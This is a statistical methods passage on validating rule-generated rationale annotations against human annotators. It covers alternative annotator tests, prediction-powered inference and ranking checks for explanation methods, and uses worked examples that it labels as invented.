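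Suppose that, over 100 requests, the rule scores higher than one expert on 40, lower on 45 and the same on 15. Then ρᵣ is 0.55 and ρₕ is 0.60. With an ε of 0.2, ρᵣ only has to exceed 0.40, but the p-value is about 0.054, which just misses significance. With the same proportions over 200 requests, the p-value would be about 0.01, and the rule would pass if it got a similar result against a second of the three experts. Without ε, the rule could not pass no matter how many requests people marked, because it is slightly worse than the experts.

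The test has a weakness when the similarity measure is Token F1. For example, suppose that in the request "Find me an airline with a meal facility", annotator A marks "find" and "airline", B marks only "airline", and C marks "airline", "meal" and "facility". The rule marks "find" and "airline". The table gives the average Token F1 with the two remaining annotators.

| Annotator left out | That annotator | Rule | All content words |
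|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The rule ties with A and scores higher than B and C. But marking every content word scores higher than all three people, and higher than the rule in two of the three comparisons. These marks are invented and cover only one request, so they prove nothing, but a researcher who reports that a rule passed should also report whether this baseline passed too.

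Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, none of which contains rationales. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Within the dataset of skin-lesion images, all the models passed for features related to colour but had difficulty with shape. A rule could likewise pass on flight requests and fail on aircraft requests, so the larger intents are worth testing separately.

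### When different people mark different texts

The alternative annotator test compares the rule with individual people, who must all have marked the same texts, but crowdworkers often annotate only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human annotations per text, but no record of who made them.

The test repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and three annotations for each, then replaces one of the three with the machine's. It calculates agreement with and without the replacement. The machine passes if it is almost certain that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. For rationales, the test should draw whole requests rather than single words, because marks within a request depend on one another.

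In simulations with known answers, the test accepted 88% of the machine annotators that were better than people when it used 100 texts, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the annotators that were worse than people. With real data, language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. One image dataset had known answers, which allowed a direct check. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

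Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if agreement between people is at least 0.2. When people hardly agree, random answers can pass because they can't lower agreement much further. The rationales in HateXplain, with an alpha of 0.49, would qualify.

### Correcting the average score

A rule that fails these tests can still be useful. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many easily obtained but possibly biased measurements with a few trusted ones. For reference explanations, the quantity to estimate might be a model's average Token F1 against human marks over a whole dataset.

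Let N be the number of requests that the rule has marked and n the number that people have also marked. For each request, s is the explanation's score against the rule's words and h is its score against the human ones. The estimate is:

Estimate = (average of s over all N requests) + (average of h − s over the n requests)

The first part is precise but may be wrong, because the rule may be too generous or too harsh. The second part measures that error on the sample and removes it. The variance is approximately:

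Variance = (variance of h − s) / n + (variance of s) / N

The most important factor is how much the difference between the rule's scores and the human scores varies. If a rule were always too harsh by exactly 0.05, a few human-marked requests would reveal the error and the correction would remove it.

Here is an invented example. The rule has marked 21,000 requests and people have marked 300 of them. The standard deviation is 0.25 for either score and 0.15 for the difference. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is:

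√(0.15² / 300 + 0.25² / 21,000) ≈ 0.009

With the human sample alone, the standard error would be 0.25 / √300, or about 0.014. To reach 0.009 without the rule, people would have to mark about 800 requests instead of 300.

Suppose the average score against the rule is 0.40 and the human-based scores in the sample are 0.05 lower on average. The corrected estimate is 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.333 to 0.367. A researcher who used only the rule would report a wrong estimate of 0.40 with a narrower interval, from 0.397 to 0.403. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found the same problem in machine translation. Supposed 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference between translation systems about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, they contained it close to 95% of the time.

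The variance formula assumes that the human-marked requests are separate from the 21,000. If they are drawn from those 21,000 instead, the standard error in the example falls from 0.0088 to 0.0086, according to a formula in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026). Mozer also notes that survey statisticians have used the same estimator since the 1970s.

The correction applies only to the average. It doesn't improve the rule's marks on individual requests, so it doesn't help someone who wants to train a model on those marks.

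### When the gain vanishes

If both scores have the same standard deviation, the rule helps only when their correlation is above about 0.5. In the example, it is 0.82. When the correlation is below about 0.5, the difference between the scores varies more than the human-based score itself, so the simple estimate is worse than one that ignores the rule.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving the rule's scores a weight λ, which the researcher calculates from the data:

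Estimate = (average of h over the n requests) + λ × (average of s over all N − average of s over the n)

If λ is 0, the rule has no influence, and if λ is 1, the formula gives the earlier simple estimate. The next table assumes that people have marked 300 of 21,000 requests and shows how many they would need to mark to get the same precision without the rule.

| Correlation between the two scores | Simple estimate | With the best λ |
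|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,600 | 2,700 |
| 0.82 | 800 | 890 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.30 | 210 | 330 |
| 0 | 150 | 300 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning, which is that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.82 saves about two thirds of the human work, but one of 0.3 saves only 9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues report moderate savings in two of their examples. Using predictions from satellite images, they needed 21 field observations instead of 35 to show that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared. In a study of gene expression, they needed 764 measurements instead of 900.

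The gain also shrinks when a rule covers few texts. Suppose the rule matches only a fifth of the sentences, as the patterns for relation extraction do. If the 300 human-marked sentences are divided proportionally between matched and unmatched sentences and the other figures stay the same, the standard error is 0.0135, compared with 0.0144 without the rule. The rule makes little difference because people still have to supply all the information about the other four fifths.

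None of the work on prediction-powered inference cited here uses rationales, so the correlation for a dependency rule is unknown. A pilot sample would give a first estimate. The researcher could also use the pilot to improve the rule, for example by adding a step that keeps "aircraft", but would then need a new sample for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the statistical guarantee depends on predictions made independently of the data used for inference. A rule adjusted to fit 300 requests will look better on those requests than on the other 20,700.

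### Do both references rank explanation methods alike?

Many studies use reference explanations to find out which explanation method is better, and for that purpose the ranking of the methods matters more than their exact scores. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues this for language models that replace people in evaluating explanations, citing research in which such models reproduced the main effects of human studies but not the exact averages. However, the argument assumes that the explanations differ in structure, so it may not apply to two attribution methods that both highlight words.

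A biased rule preserves the order of the two methods if the bias affects both equally, but may change it otherwise. In these invented examples, the bias is a method's score against the rule's labels minus its score against human labels.

| | Score against the rule | Bias | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bias: method A | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| Equal bias: method B | 0.38 | −0.05 | 0.43 |
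| Unequal bias: method A | 0.42 | +0.06 | 0.36 |
| Unequal bias: method B | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |

The first case could occur if the rule drops "aircraft" and both methods highlight it, so both lose about the same number of points. The second could occur if method A and the rule both tend to pick content words whatever the model does. A then gets a higher score against the rule, which reverses the order. If people also tend to pick content words, A comes first against both references, and comparing the rule with people can't reveal the problem. Omar and colleagues describe bias that people and machines share as a limitation of every test based on human annotations.

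A simple check is to score several explanation methods against both references on the human-marked sample and compare the two rankings. Kendall's tau compares them by counting pairs of methods. Six methods form 15 pairs, so if the two references agree on the order of 13 and disagree on two, tau is (13 − 2) / 15, or 0.73. Poerner and colleagues' newsgroup rankings were similar for both references and covered 19 methods. With only six methods, one or two near-ties can change tau considerably, so the researcher should also look at the size of the score differences.

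Gao and colleagues take a more informative approach, applying prediction-powered inference directly to the difference between two systems on the same texts. For explanations, h becomes the difference between two methods' scores against human labels, and s becomes the difference between their scores against the rule's labels. Suppose method A scores 0.02 higher than B against human labels, the standard deviation of h is 0.20, and the correlation between h and s is 0.6. With 300 human-marked requests alone, the 95% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.043, so B might be better. If the estimate were also 0.02 after adding the rule's scores with the best λ, the interval would run from 0.002 to 0.038, which favours A.

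The relevant correlation is between the differences, and it can be much lower than the correlation between the scores, because requests that are easy for every method raise all the scores together but provide little evidence about which method is better. A negative correlation is also useful because λ can be negative, so a rule that reliably favours the wrong method is still informative once human labels reveal the pattern.

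Scoring both methods on the same requests is usually more efficient than using different requests for each. Gao and colleagues found that, across six translation datasets, using different texts for each system increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181% on average. They also warn that the usual test can produce too many false differences when the human sample is small, and suggest a permutation test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution.

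If a researcher applies one average correction to both methods, it cancels out when the scores are subtracted, leaving the rule's original ranking. Mozer shows that more human labels don't reduce this kind of error. More machine judgements don't solve it either. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a language model compared items in pairs to find the best ones. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found from 0.50 to only 0.51. Correcting the model's bias raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

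The scoring measure can also affect the ranking. Muscato and colleagues note that Token F1 ignores how important each word is and treats words with the same meaning as different. The area under the precision-recall curve at least uses the graded scores. The same correction works for this measure because it gives each request its own score.

All these intervals treat the human reference as fixed. Three other people might mark different words, and their marks might favor a different method. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that when language models act as judges, disagreement between them adds an error that remains however many items they score. With 13 hours of annotation, it may therefore be better to have nine people mark 100 requests each, with three people per request, than to have the same three people mark all 300.
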